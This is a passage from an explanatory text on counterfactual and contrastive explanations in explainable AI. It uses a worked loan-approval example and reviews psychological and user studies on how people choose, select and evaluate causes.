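- x is the original input, here the refused application, and x′ is the altered one.
- h is the model, so h(x′) is its output for the altered application.
- y′ is the output the explainee wanted, here approval.
- ℓ is the loss, a penalty that grows as the model's output gets further from y′.
- θ measures the distance between the altered input and the original.
- C is a positive number that sets how much distance counts against the loss.

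In the loan example, suppose that 20,000 of income, 1 missed payment and 5 years in the job each count as one unit, and that the program adds up the changes. Raising the income from 40,000 to 66,000 is then a change of 26,000 ÷ 20,000 = 1.3 units.

| Altered application | Score | Distance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Income of 66,000 | 0 | 1.3 |
| 1 missed payment and income of 50,000 | 0 | 1.5 |
| No missed payments | 0.3 | 2.0 |
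| 16 years in the job | 0 | 2.6 |

The program would therefore report that the bank would have approved the loan if the applicant's income had been 66,000. This result depends on three choices unrelated to the bank's model.

The units are one of them. If one unit were 15,000 of income instead of 20,000, the distance for the income of 66,000 would rise to 1.73, and the distance for the mixed change would be shorter, at 1.67.

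The best answer also depends on how the changes are combined. Adding them up gives the Manhattan distance, and Delaney and colleagues note that it favours answers that alter few features. With straight-line distance (the square root of the summed squares), the best answer changes everything a little, to an income of about 53,800, 4.7 years in the job and 1.45 missed payments, which is impossible because missed payments come in whole numbers.

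Finally, C has to be small enough. Suppose the loss is 1 for a refusal and 0 for an approval. The value being minimized is then 1 for the unchanged application and 1.3 × C for the one with an income of 66,000. With C = 1, the unchanged application has the lower value, so the program would return an application that the bank still refuses. Any C below about 0.77 avoids this.

A search for the smallest change can also find inputs that make no sense. An image classifier may change its label when a few pixels are altered in a way no person would notice, and a user learns nothing from two pictures that look identical. Delaney and colleagues cite work in which, for some kinds of data, up to 30% of the generated cases were unlike the model's training data. Many newer methods therefore require x′ to be plausible. Kuhl and colleagues describe two versions of this requirement, one that keeps the search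 in regions where real cases are common and another that only accepts cases from the training data. Under the stricter version, a bank could only point the applicant to an approved application already in its records.

### Whether people would choose the smallest change

The missed payments seem a more natural explanation for a bank employee to give than the applicant's income, and the employee would probably not tell the applicant to earn 65% more. Hesslow's account shows why. Compare the applicant with the customer from the first section, who has an income of 60,000, no missed payments and 5 years in the job. The bank would still refuse the applicant with that customer's income (a score of −0.3), or with both the customer's income and years in the job (−0.1). With only the customer's payment record, the applicant would score 0.3 and be approved. The missed payments therefore explain why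 the bank refused this applicant when it approves customers like that one.

The search gives a different answer because it does not account for what other customers are like. It recommends an income higher than the comparison customer's. This is still a true statement about the model, and it may be more useful to an applicant who is about to change jobs and cannot undo a missed payment. But it is hard to defend as the answer people would give. Kuhl and colleagues summarise psychological evidence that people who imagine how an event could have gone differently tend to change whatever was exceptional, recent or under someone's control, and distance in the formula does not measure any of these.

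Delaney and colleagues tested directly whether people make the smallest change. They trained an image classifier on handwritten digits and picked 50 it had misclassified, such as a 5 it had read as a 3. They gave 42 computer science students a simple drawing tool and asked them to edit each picture so that the classifier would label it correctly. They told half of the students to make the smallest changes needed. The researchers then ran four well-known counterfactual methods on the same pictures.

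The students changed the pictures far more than three of the four methods did. The fourth, Revise, redraws the picture with a generative model, and its changes were about as large as the students' or larger. Students told to change as little as possible made smaller edits than the other students, but still larger ones than those three methods made. The students mostly turned the picture into a good example of the correct digit. By the researchers' estimate, the classifier's confidence in the correct class averaged 0.94 for the students' pictures and between 0.33 and 0.66 for the four methods' pictures.

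Five more students edited 30 doodles, with similar results. One doodle showed a helicopter that the classifier had misclassified as a mushroom. The students added rotor blades, while the methods that produced an answer changed a few pixels, with no visible effect.

These results count against the claim that people explain by giving the smallest change, but the task was rather like repairing a picture. A student who wants to be sure that a program reads a 5 as a 5 has good reason to change more than necessary, and nobody in the experiment had to understand the edited picture afterwards. The students also knew what a 5 or a helicopter normally looks like. A loan applicant may have only a vague idea of a typical approved customer, and might learn more from seeing exactly where the decision changes.

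### Knowing which foil the explainee has in mind

The students' instructions included both the program's label and the correct one, but an explanation system often isn't told the foil, because a user may ask only "why?". Miller reports that Lipton rejected the obvious solution of reading "why P?" as "why P rather than not-P?", because answering that question amounts to giving all the causes of P, which loses the advantage of a contrastive question.

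A search for the nearest input with any other label avoids giving all the causes by choosing a foil itself. If the arthropod program labels a picture a beetle, the search will arrive at a fly, which differs from a beetle in one feature. A user who had expected a spider, which differs in four, would get a correct explanation of why the label was not "fly" when they wanted to know why it was not "spider".

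With only two possible outputs, the problem seems to disappear, since the alternative to refusal is approval. However, the philosophers Jeroen Van Bouwel and Erik Weber, whose distinctions Miller adopts, show that people can contrast more than outcomes. They can ask why a thing has one property rather than another, why it differs from some other thing, or why it has changed over time. All three questions arise for the loan:

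- "Why did you refuse me rather than approve me?" The search answers this question, and any of the four changes in the table would do.
- "Why did you refuse me when you approved my colleague?" Suppose the colleague has the same income and years in the job but no missed payments. Then only the missed payments can answer the question, and a statement about an income of 66,000 is beside the point.
- "Why did you refuse me this year when you approved me last year?" Suppose that last year the applicant earned 38,000 after 2 years in the job and had missed no payments, for a score of 0.1. Income and years in the job have both improved since then, so again the missed payments are the answer.

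When the contrast is with the colleague or with last year, the system only has to compare two real cases, with no need to search. The Difference Condition applies directly.

The foil can also be something the system could never output. The user in Miller's example asks why the program did not label the eight-legged animal an octopus. No change to the picture would produce that label, and the correct reply is that the program only classifies arthropods. Van Bouwel and Weber also deny that every question has a foil. They think people who are merely curious often want to know how a fact came about, and a system that always required a contrast would serve them badly.

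Miller suggests that a system could ask the user for the foil, or infer it from what would normally have happened, or even from the user's eye movements and gestures. Asking seems the most reliable when there is time. Brian Lim and Anind Dey found in several user studies that people often ask "why not?" questions unprompted, and in doing so they name the foil.

Guessing the foil may make an explanation less helpful. Delaney and colleagues describe an experiment by Carrie Cai and colleagues in which 1,150 people drew common objects for a classifier to identify. When the classifier got a drawing wrong, examples of the object the person had meant to draw improved people's understanding of the system, but examples from other classes that resembled the drawing did not. Cai and colleagues thought the contrasting examples had surprised people. Delaney and colleagues add that people could see examples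 from three different classes at once, so no single foil was clear.

### What people learn from counterfactuals

Most of the methods have never been tested in this way. Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, cite a review which found that 21% of papers on counterfactual explanation reported any test with users. Delaney and colleagues give 31% for the same review, but both groups report that about 7% of the papers tested a method's distinctive features.

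In one of the more careful experiments, Warren and colleagues built a simulated app that calculates whether a person is over the legal alcohol limit for driving. It uses a standard formula with five inputs: units of alcohol, body weight, time spent drinking, gender, and whether the stomach is full. The 127 participants first predicted the app's result for 40 people, and after each prediction they saw the correct answer with some text. One group read counterfactual explanations, for example that John would have been under the limit with 3 units instead of 4. Another group read causal explanations ("John is over the limit because he drank 4 units"). The control group read only a description ("John is over the limit"). Everyone then predicted 40 new cases without feedback or explanations, and rated their satisfaction and trust.

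| | Counterfactual | Causal | Description only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Participants | 41 | 43 | 43 |
| Correct predictions, both phases | 63.6% | 61.4% | 59.0% |
| Satisfaction (maximum 40) | 27.8 | 22.8 | 25.9 |
| Trust (maximum 40) | 26.2 | 20.2 | 23.1 |

Participants who read counterfactuals predicted significantly better than the control group, though the gain was less than two cases in 40. They did not predict significantly better than participants who read causal explanations, but they were clearly more satisfied and more trusting. People therefore preferred the contrastive form by a wide margin, even though any advantage in understanding over causal explanations was too small to establish. Later sections discuss why ratings and understanding differ.

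The counterfactual group's ratings were higher than the causal group's, but not significantly higher than those of people who got no explanation. Much of the gap between the two kinds of explanation came from the low ratings for causal explanations, which averaged below those for a bare description. Warren and colleagues suggest this is because the causal sentence adds nothing new, since the participant can already see that John drank 4 units. The counterfactual sentence adds a second case, in which someone just like John drinks 3 units and is under the limit. The experiment therefore compared more information with less, as well as contrastive with non-contrastive wording. A causal rule, such as "anyone like John is over the limit after 4 units or more", would have been a fairer comparison.

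The kind of feature made a larger difference than the kind of explanation. Between the two phases, participants got better at predictions that depended on gender or a full stomach, but not at those that depended on units, weight or time. Warren and colleagues link this to the number of different values each feature had, which ranged from 2 for gender to 60 for drinking time. They had expected people to find categories easier, partly because people rarely think of changing a continuous quantity such as speed when they imagine how an accident could have been avoided. The usual search does not favor categories, and in the loan example it selected income, the feature with the most possible values.

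Celar and Byrne (2023) also studied decisions about drink-driving and again found people were more satisfied with counterfactual than with causal explanations. Both kinds again improved predictions equally. But when participants had to decide whether they themselves would drive, those given counterfactual explanations agreed more often with the system's recommendation. This is the best evidence so far that the contrastive form affects what people do. That effect is a benefit only if the recommendation is right. Warren and colleagues cite an experiment by Jasper van der Waa and colleagues with a simulated app for insulin doses, in which people given contrastive rules felt they understood the system better. But they predicted its advice no better than people without explanations, and they tended to follow the advice even when it was wrong.

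Larger gains appeared in the Alien Zoo, a game in which players choose from five plants to feed a pack of imaginary aliens. A hidden model decides from each meal whether the pack grows or shrinks. Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022), in *Let's Go to the Alien Zoo*, gave all players a summary of their choices after every second round, and also gave half of them counterfactuals, each showing a meal that would have done better. Nobody has prior beliefs about what these aliens eat, so the players' existing knowledge could not affect the result.

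In the first experiment, with 39 players in the analysis, pack growth depended on three of the plants. After 12 rounds, no player without counterfactuals had a pack larger than the minimum of two, while the packs of players with counterfactuals were growing. In a second experiment, with 43 players and only two relevant plants, some players managed without counterfactuals, but those who had them were ahead from the fifth round. In both experiments, players with counterfactuals found the feedback more helpful.

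The effect was large partly because players with counterfactuals could copy the suggested meal without knowing why it was better, while the other players never saw a better meal. Kuhl and colleagues also asked players which plants mattered. In the harder game, players with counterfactuals judged an average of 3.0 of the 5 plants correctly, compared with 1.9 for the others, so they had learned something beyond the meals themselves. In the easier game, the averages were 3.2 and 3.0, not a reliable difference, even though the gap in performance was large.

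Kuhl and colleagues also used the Alien Zoo to test explanations that show the smallest change. Byrne (2019), in *Counterfactuals in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, had warned that not all counterfactuals help people equally. Kuhl and colleagues expected plausible counterfactuals to help more than the closest ones, because plausible examples would give players a better idea of the data behind the game. One group saw the closest better meal, while the other saw only meals from the model's training data, which usually differed more from what the player had chosen. The researchers recruited 100 players and kept 74 after checks on attention and effort.

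Contrary to the study's hypothesis, players who saw the closest meals had larger packs in the last two of the 12 rounds, although the two groups did not differ significantly over the whole game. Those players were no better than the other group at naming the relevant plants. When asked whether the feedback had helped them, the groups gave almost identical average ratings, 3.70 and 3.64 out of 5.

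Lipton's theory offers a possible explanation. He held that a sensible contrastive question needs a fact and a foil with largely similar histories, so that the differences stand out. If a suggested meal differs from the player's own in one plant, the player can see what that plant does, but with four differences they have to guess which plants mattered. Kuhl and colleagues similarly suggest that larger differences may have put more strain on players, and that a near miss may have motivated them.

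In the drawing experiment, people editing pictures made large changes towards a typical example, but people learning to feed aliens seem to do better with small changes. The two tasks are very different, and a player who has never met the aliens cannot recognise a typical meal. Still, the counterfactuals people construct may be a poor guide to the ones they would learn most from, which is a difficulty for anyone who wants to copy human explanation.

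### Mistaking the model for the world

Counterfactuals can also mislead people about causes. In ordinary conversation, "if you had worn a coat, you would not have caught a cold" is a claim about what causes colds. But most machine-learning models capture only correlations, so a change that alters the prediction may have no effect on the actual outcome.

Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, tested whether people notice the difference. They asked 93 people to advise a friend, Tom, who wanted a higher salary. One group considered only nine factors that might go with a high salary, from an advanced degree to an office plant and a rented penthouse. A second group also learned that an AI system had used these factors to predict that Tom earned less than £30,000. A third group learned this too and read a counterfactual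 for each factor, for example that the system would have predicted £30,000 or more if Tom had owned an office plant.

Participants who read counterfactuals were more willing to recommend that Tom do these things to raise his salary. But they did not rate the factors as better predictors of salary than participants who knew only the system's prediction did. The counterfactuals therefore seem to have changed beliefs about causes specifically. There was no effect for education and employment sector, which people already considered causes of a higher salary.

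In a second experiment with 271 people, Tešić and Hahn told half of the participants in a note that AI systems learn correlations, and that a factor may go with a higher salary without causing it. Among participants who read counterfactuals, the note lowered recommendations to the level of those who had seen only the prediction. The researchers had made up the explanations, and real systems may seldom cite a factor like an office plant. They also inferred causal beliefs from participants' recommendations, which can reflect other things, such as a feeling that a plant would do no harm.

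The danger is different in the loan example. An applicant who raises their income to 66,000 would get the loan, because the model makes the decision. The mistake would be to conclude that earning 66,000 makes people more likely to repay. A bank could prevent this with a short note, like the one in the experiment, saying that the explanation describes how the bank decides and not what makes people repay.

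## Selecting a few causes out of many

Comparing the fact with a foil rules out the causes they share, but it often leaves several others. The psychologist Denis Hilton took a story a few paragraphs long about a fatal car accident and diagrammed everything that led to the accident. According to Miller, the diagram had more than 20 events and 30 causes, all relevant. Anyone explaining the accident to a friend would mention one or two causes. The full list would be too much to take in, and the friend could guess most of it.

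Hesslow argued that people do not pick causes arbitrarily, because different people tend to pick the same ones. Psychologists have looked for the rules behind the choice, often by giving people a short story about a mishap and asking what caused it or what would have prevented it.

### The rules people seem to follow

The best-known rule is to cite whatever was abnormal. Hilton and Slugoski (1986) proposed it in *Knowledge-Based Causal Attribution* because people's judgements deviated systematically from covariation models such as Kelley's. A common example is the 1986 explosion of the space shuttle Challenger. The explosion required both faulty seals and oxygen in the atmosphere, but the seals are a much better explanation because, as with Hesslow's burning house, oxygen is also present in the normal cases. An abnormal condition meets two criteria: the event would not have happened without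 it, and it distinguishes this case from normal ones. When nobody has named a foil, the normal case in effect serves as one.

In the most famous experiment on abnormality, Kahneman and Tversky (1981, *The Simulation Heuristic*) told students about Mr Jones, a banker who stops at an amber light on his way home, although he could easily have driven through. When the light changes he sets off, and a teenager on drugs drives a truck into his car and kills him. In one version, Mr Jones had left work at his regular time but taken an unusual route along the shore. In the other, he had taken his regular route but left early. The students then completed the sentence "If only ..." as his family might have done. The table counts each student's first answer.

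| What the student changed | Unusual route | Unusual time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The route | 33 | 8 |
| The time he left work | 2 | 16 |
| His stop at the amber light | 14 | 19 |
| The truck driver's presence | 13 | 18 |
| Something else | 3 | 1 |

(The counts add up to slightly more than the 62 and 61 students in the two groups.)

Students were far more likely to change the route or the time when it was unusual. But abnormality did not fully determine their answers. In the version with the unusual time, the most common answer was that Mr Jones should have driven through the amber light, even though his family knew he often stopped at amber lights.

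Kahneman and Tversky asked students to read about a man killed in a crash at a junction and write how it might have been avoided. No student wrote that he would have lived if he had reached the junction two or three seconds earlier. They conclude that people prefer to undo an event by imagining something exceptional back to normal, rather than by changing a continuous quantity from one arbitrary value to another. The usual methods of searching for counterfactuals do not favour changes that restore what is normal.

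Miller describes the participants as identifying primary causes, but they were only imagining how the accident could have been avoided. Kahneman and Tversky regard the drugged driver as the natural cause, yet relatively few students removed him from the scene. The choice also depended on whose relatives the students answered for. In a further version with more about the driver, 68% of those who answered for his relatives removed him, while only 28% of those who answered for Mr Jones's relatives mentioned him at all.

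Other experiments suggest that people focus on what someone could control. Vittorio Girotto and colleagues wrote a story about Mr Bianchi, who comes home late and finds his wife unconscious. She later dies. He was late because he had stopped at a bar and because of three unintended delays, such as abnormal traffic. Participants overwhelmingly chose to undo the stop at the bar, wherever it came in the sequence and whether or not it was normal for him. They were less inclined to undo it when something such as an asthma attack had forced him to stop. In a similar study, Rachel McCloy and Ruth Byrne included several stops that were all under the man's control. Participants asked for causes were more likely to name an inappropriate stop, such as one for a burger, than an appropriate one, such as a visit to his parents.

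People also prefer intentional actions to accidents and natural events as explanations. Hilton and colleagues varied the origin of the ice that caused a road accident. Participants thought that deliberate spraying was the best explanation, an accidental spill was a worse one, and water from a storm was the worst.

The evidence that people favour recent causes is more mixed. Dale Miller and Saku Gunasegaram asked people to play a teacher choosing exam questions. Those who believed the students had already studied chose easier questions, as if they expected more blame for a decision made last. But in the experiment with the ice, people had little preference for the later of two events of the same type. And when each event in a story causes the next, people tend to imagine the first one happening differently.

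Philosophers have added criteria that depend on how the causes work together. Lipton held that people prefer necessary causes. Suppose that either of two mutations makes a beetle grow long wings, but only at a certain temperature. The temperature is a better explanation than the mutation the beetle actually has, because the other mutation would also have produced long wings. Woodward and others add robustness. A robust cause would still have produced the effect if other conditions had been somewhat different.

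Nobody has combined these rules into a procedure that a program could follow. Mr Bianchi's decision outweighed abnormal events, but no experiment has ranked all the criteria against each other. Even the rule about abnormality has exceptions. Lara Kirfel and colleagues found in 2022 that people prefer the abnormal cause when the outcome needed both causes, but the normal one when either cause alone would have been enough.

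### Putting a number on responsibility

A measure from computer science makes one part of this precise. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, define a cause's degree of responsibility for an outcome as

1/(N + 1)

where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that cause. If a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0, no single vote made the difference. Five of the other voters would have to switch, making it 6–5, before one more switch could change the winner. Each vote therefore has a responsibility of 1/6. In a 5–4 election, each of the winner's votes has a responsibility of 1, because N is 0.

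Miller favours this measure because AI researchers can adopt it easily and because it has done well in an experiment. Tobias Gerstenberg and David Lagnado had teams count triangles in a picture, and each team won or lost depending on the combined accuracy of its players' counts. A version of the measure was better than two rival models at predicting how much responsibility people assigned to each player. One of the rivals was based only on how far off each player's count was.

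For the loan, however, the measure scores all three inputs equally. A large enough change to any one of them would have led to approval, so N is 0 and each input has a responsibility of 1.

The tie disappears if only normal alternatives count. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) reviews a refined definition of causality that takes normality and typicality into account. Suppose an average applicant has an income of 45,000, no missed payments and 5 years in the job, and the bank considers only values between the average applicant's and this applicant's. Within those limits, every application with a missed payment fails and every application without one succeeds. The missed payments then have a responsibility of 1 and the other inputs 0. The ranking comes from the choice of what counts as normal, which the responsibility formula does not supply. Chockler and Halpern also deliberately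 leave out intentions, so their measure cannot reproduce people's preference for intentional causes.

### Causes and probabilities

Miller's finding that causes satisfy people more than probabilities do covers two different claims, and he adds that truth and likelihood are still important.

Whether a statistic is a good explanation depends on the question. Suppose someone draws a red ball from a bag and asks why it is red. "Because all the balls in the bag are red" is a poor answer, since it does not explain how this ball came to be red. "Because someone painted it" is better. But if the question is why a red ball came out of the bag, the statistic is a good answer, because the contents of the bag determine what comes out. Miller gives the example of a student who asks why they got 50% in an exam. Hearing that most students got about 50% will not satisfy them. Hearing why most students did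 so would help, and hearing what they themselves got wrong would be better still.

The other claim is that people do not always prefer the explanation most likely to be true. Oxygen was certainly present when the Challenger shuttle exploded, while the faulty seals were only a likely cause, yet people prefer to explain the explosion by the seals because they already take the oxygen for granted. Hilton (1991) says causal explanations should be informative, relevant and clear as well as probably true.

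People can also judge one explanation more probable and another better. When asked why Fred went to a restaurant, participants in a study by John Leddo and colleagues rated "he was hungry and had money in his pocket" as more likely than "he was hungry". It cannot be more likely, because whenever the first is true, the second is true as well. John McClure and Hilton found that people also gave the combined explanation a higher probability, but usually still considered the goal alone the best explanation.

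For the loan formula, the second claim hardly matters, because the bank's inputs are known. It matters more for methods such as LIME, which only estimate what a complicated model did. Miller suggests that if a system is meant to win people's trust, its designers could give simplicity, generality and coherence at least as much weight as likelihood. This is hard to accept when the explanation is uncertain, since people would trust the system because of an explanation that is less likely to be true.

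Miller's claim about statistics raises a different problem. "Because you missed two payments" gives the applicant a cause of the refusal. If they ask why missed payments count against them, the bank may only be able to say that past customers with missed payments defaulted more often. By Miller's account, this will not satisfy anyone unless the bank can also explain why those customers defaulted, and the model contains no such explanation.

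### Cutting the loan explanation to one cause

In Miller's example of a normal case used as the foil, a program that assesses the risk of glaucoma compares a patient with typical people who do not have the disease. A bank can do the same with its average applicant, whose score is 2.25 + 0.5 − 2.0 = 0.75. The refused applicant scored −1.3, a gap of 2.05, and a feature attribution divides it up:

| Feature | Applicant | Average applicant | Contribution | Share of the gap |
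| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Income | 40,000 | 45,000 | −0.25 | 12% |
| Missed payments | 2 | 0 | −1.6 | 78% |
| Years in job | 3 | 5 | −0.2 | 10% |

If the bank keeps only the top entry, the explanation is "because you missed two payments". Several of the rules support this choice. The missed payments are the applicant's most unusual feature, measured by effect on the score, and the applicant probably had some control over them. They are also a fairly robust cause, because an otherwise average person with two missed payments would still score −0.85. An otherwise average person with the applicant's income would score 0.5, and one with 3 years in the job would score 0.55, so the bank would approve both.

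Many systems already shorten an attribution like this by showing only the largest entries. Here the largest entries are also the most abnormal, but only because the bank measured each contribution from a normal case. In the simplest attribution from the first section, the largest entry was income, which counted toward approval.

People and training data may also disagree about what is normal. Suppose the bank trained its model in a wealthy city where the average applicant earned 70,000, had 2 missed payments and had spent 5 years in their job. That average applicant scores 0.4, so the gap is now 1.7. Income accounts for 1.5 of it, or 88%, and missed payments for none. The bank would tell the same applicant that their income was too low. If they live in a town where most people earn about 45,000, this may baffle them.

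Choosing a better average would not solve the whole problem, because "normal" can also mean "as it should be", and an average does not show which behaviour people disapprove of. In McCloy and Byrne's experiment, people cited the stop for a burger because they disapproved of it. Missing a payment breaks an agreement even if most customers do it, so people might well cite the missed payments in the wealthy city too.

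Control also has two meanings. The experiments concern what someone could have done differently in the past, and missed payments fit that description well. But an applicant who wants to reapply needs to know what they can still change, and they can't undo missed payments. The participants also read about other people's misfortunes, and someone who has just been refused a loan may not select causes in the same way.

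### What people infer from a single cause

Hilton distinguishes two reasons for not mentioning a cause. In backgrounding, the explainer still considers it a cause but leaves it out as irrelevant to the question. In discounting, a person learns of another cause and so thinks the first is less likely to have been a cause at all. A homeowner may think the new sprinkler made the lawn wet, then hear that it rained overnight and decide that it must have been the rain. The sprinkler and the rain could both have contributed, but many experiments have found that people discount causes in this way.

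A selective explanation can lead people to discount a cause that was only backgrounded. The bank leaves income out of its explanation because it accounts for only 12% of the gap. An applicant who had suspected that their income was the problem reads about the missed payments and discounts income altogether. Suppose they reapply a year later, when the missed payments are off their record, but now earn 30,000. The score is 1.5 + 0.4 − 2.0 = −0.1, so the bank refuses them again, even though nothing in its first explanation was false.

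People may also reject a true explanation because they can think of an exception. In a 1989 experiment, Byrne told participants that if there was a lightning storm there was a forest fire, and that there had been a storm. Most concluded that there had been a fire. Far fewer did so when she added that if there were dry leaves on the ground there was a forest fire, because they could then imagine a storm without dry leaves and without a fire. Similarly, the applicant could know someone with two missed payments and three years in the job who has a loan from the same bank. If this acquaintance earns 80,000, their score is 0.7, but the applicant, unaware of the income, would conclude that the bank had given a false reason.

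Readers doubt an explanation when they think of exceptions to it. One remedy is to mention the condition, as in "because you missed two payments, which the bank accepts only from people with a higher income". This adds a second cause, and an explanation of a more complicated model would need many such conditions. A designer would have to find out which exceptions readers are likely to think of.

Selection can also make a mere correlation look like a cause in the world. The office plant experiment showed that counterfactuals have this effect, and selection could strengthen it. Suppose the bank's model also subtracts 1.6 from applications made after midnight, because customers who applied then defaulted more often in the past. An otherwise average applicant who applied at 1 a.m. would score −0.85. The late hour accounts for the whole gap between this score and the average. It is also unusual,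 recent and under the applicant's control, and people treat such events as causes, although applying at night presumably does not make anyone less able to repay.

### Tests of selective explanations

In an early experiment that Miller describes, Todd Kulesza and colleagues explained song recommendations to users of a music site, varying how correct the explanations were and how many of the underlying causes they covered. Explanations that were both correct and complete gave people the most accurate picture of the system, though they took more effort to use. Participants liked correct but incomplete explanations least and asked for more clarification. Selective explanations are by definition correct but incomplete, so this result counts against the idea that people always want just one or two causes. However, Kulesza and colleagues had not selected causes by the rules people use, and a better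 selection might have produced better results.

In *Selective Explanations*, Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used people's own judgements to decide what to keep in an explanation. Participants judged whether film reviews were positive or negative with help from an AI system. LIME made the first selection by picking the ten words in each review that contributed most to the system's answer, and the screen highlighted them in blue for positive and red for negative. A second program, trained on people's comments on ten other reviews, then predicted which of the ten words people would consider relevant and turned the rest grey.

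In the first study, with 118 participants, each person supplied these comments themselves. One group wrote down the words they considered important, and another agreed or disagreed with the words LIME had chosen. A control group saw the original highlights. Both groups with selective explanations found the system more useful than the control group did and felt they understood it better, but they judged the reviews no more accurately. Asking people to write down words also worked poorly, because they gave an average of only 11 different words, compared with 52 in the group that responded to LIME's choices, and nearly all the most common ones were positive, such as "masterpiece".

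The second study had 161 participants and used the pooled comments of people from the first, so nobody had to supply their own. The system was wrong about half of the 20 reviews each person saw, and one pair of groups saw reviews drawn at random:

| Random reviews | Original highlights | Selective highlights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct judgements | 74.6% | 81.8% |
| Agreed with the system | 69.0% | 63.3% |
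| Agreed with the system when it was wrong | 44.4% | 31.5% |

All three differences are statistically significant. The improvement came almost entirely from people rejecting more of the system's wrong answers. Half of the system's answers were wrong, so the figures imply that people agreed with correct answers about as often as before, in roughly 94% and 95% of cases.

The result is less secure than the table suggests. Selective highlights did not help two other groups who judged the same fixed set of reviews as in the first study. If anything, those groups did slightly worse. Lai and colleagues blame the fixed set, because mistakes in the first study were concentrated on two of its reviews. The system was also much more accurate on ordinary reviews, at 85%, than it was in the experiment. If people behaved the same way with a normal mix of right and wrong answers, their accuracy would rise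 from about 88% to 91%, a gain of 3 points instead of 7.

It is also unclear whether selection itself caused the improvement. When the system was wrong, 35.9% of the original highlights pointed to the correct answer. Greying out the words that people considered irrelevant raised this to 43.5%, because those words had often misled the system. In effect, the participants received a hint from other people who could already tell a good review from a bad one. A fair comparison would have needed a group whose highlights were greyed out at random. Lai and colleagues doubt that the benefit would appear if the people supplying the judgements knew little about the task, as might be true of loan applicants asked what predicts default.

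Selecting by relevance can also hide what a person most needs to know. In the example of the midnight application, most people would call the hour irrelevant to a loan, so the program would grey it out, even though it was the reason for the refusal. Lai and colleagues acknowledge a tension between selection and faithfulness, which is why they greyed out words instead of deleting them. They also suggest two other ways to select, though they tested neither. For engineers looking for errors, the program would do the opposite and highlight whatever people find surprising, and for loan applicants who want to reapply, it would select features they can change.

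Newer experiments bear on selection only indirectly. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), which had 288 participants, feature-based explanations did not make decisions significantly more accurate than the other interfaces did. People may not read explanations closely enough for their contents to matter much. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports that participants' first choices were right 65.4% of the time when made in under two seconds and 64.6% of the time when they took over 20 seconds. Many also missed an attention test placed in the explanations, though the researchers admit they hid it too well. Such readers are more likely to take in a short explanation, but they are also unlikely to wonder what it leaves out.

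The wording of an explanation may matter as much as the selection of causes. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) compared four explanation conditions over 6,400 decisions. The conditions affected how often participants followed the AI's prediction, but not how often they were right. More convincing text seems to have increased participants' agreement with the AI up to a point, but agreement fell when the persuasion became extreme.

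## Simplicity, breadth and coherence as marks of quality

Someone who has selected a few causes still has to decide whether the resulting explanation is better than its rivals. Philosophers of science compare theories by properties they call explanatory virtues, and researchers in explainable AI have borrowed three of them. An explanation is simpler than a rival if it needs fewer causes or assumptions, and broader if it accounts for more facts. It is coherent if its parts fit together and agree with what people already have good reason to believe.

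Authors use these words in different ways. In *A Brief Summary of Explanatory Virtues*, Zukerman (2024) sorted the virtues found in 16 works of philosophy, psychology and cognitive science into 22 kinds. Most who use the word "unification" mean explaining more kinds of facts with the same theoretical content, but Lipton meant avoiding fundamentally new kinds of phenomena.

Philosophers also disagree about what the virtues are good for. Van Fraassen thought consistency helps people understand the world, but simplicity is only a reason to use a theory, whether or not it is true. Isaac Newton believed that simple explanations are more often true, because "nature is pleased with simplicity". A bank that knows its own formula needs simplicity only to decide what to tell the applicant. But a researcher who studies a neural network may have several hypotheses about what it computes and want to know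 whether the simplest is the most likely to be right.

### Thagard's theory of explanatory coherence

The philosopher Paul Thagard (1989) combined the three virtues in one theory of how people choose between hypotheses, with cases such as medical diagnosis and jury reasoning in mind. On his theory, a hypothesis becomes more plausible if it explains more observations, needs fewer other hypotheses to do so, and has weaker competitors.

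Thagard also turned the theory into a computer program called ECHO. Each observation and each hypothesis is a node in a network, and each node has an activation, a number that measures how acceptable the claim is. Positive links connect a hypothesis to whatever it explains, and negative links connect claims that contradict each other. The nodes pass activation along the links until the numbers stop changing, and the program accepts the claims that end with high activation.

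In 1993 Stephen Read and Amy Marcus-Newhall tested some of the theory's predictions on people. In one story, Cheryl has felt tired, gained weight and had an upset stomach. She could be pregnant, which would explain all three symptoms. Or she could have stopped exercising and have both mononucleosis and a virus, with each of the three explaining one symptom. In ECHO, pregnancy would have positive links to three observations and each of the other causes to only one. If the program treated pregnancy as a rival to the other three, pregnancy would tend to win.

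The participants also rated pregnancy higher, whether they were judging how good the explanations were or how probable. But pregnancy is both the simpler and the broader explanation, so the story can't show which virtue mattered.

Pregnancy may also just be the more probable explanation. If each of the four conditions had an independent probability of 0.1, the three ailments together would have a probability of 0.001, a hundredth of the probability of pregnancy. Lombrozo (2007), in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, points out that Read and Marcus-Newhall had collected people's estimates of each condition's probability. In every story, the product of the estimates for the three separate causes was lower than the estimate for the single cause. People who cared only about probability would have given the same answers.

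### Choosing the simple explanation when it is less likely

David Lagnado had tried to separate simplicity from probability in an earlier study. He gave 20 computer science graduate students a choice between one disease and a pair of diseases, and told them how probable each option was. Most chose the more probable option, and had no preference when the probabilities were equal. But each student saw the problem with all three sets of probabilities, which made the experiment's purpose rather obvious.

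Lombrozo used imaginary diseases on a planet called Zorg, so that participants had no beliefs about how common they were. An alien named Treda has two symptoms. Tritchet's syndrome always causes both, while Morad's disease always causes one and a Humel infection always causes the other. In the first experiment, which had 48 participants, those who got no information about frequency had to choose the most satisfying explanation, and 96% chose the single disease, Tritchet's syndrome. Asked why, 39% of these people said it was more likely, 39% said it was enough to explain both symptoms, and 17% appealed to simplicity. Some of them may have assumed that all three diseases were equally common, in which case the single disease would be more likely.

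Lombrozo's later experiments therefore included the frequency of each disease. Suppose the single disease has a prior probability (its probability before considering the symptoms) of 0.01, while the other two are independent and have priors of 0.2 each. The pair then has a prior of 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, four times that of the single disease. Both explanations guarantee the symptoms, so observing them does not change the ratio, and a doctor who wants to be right should choose the pair.

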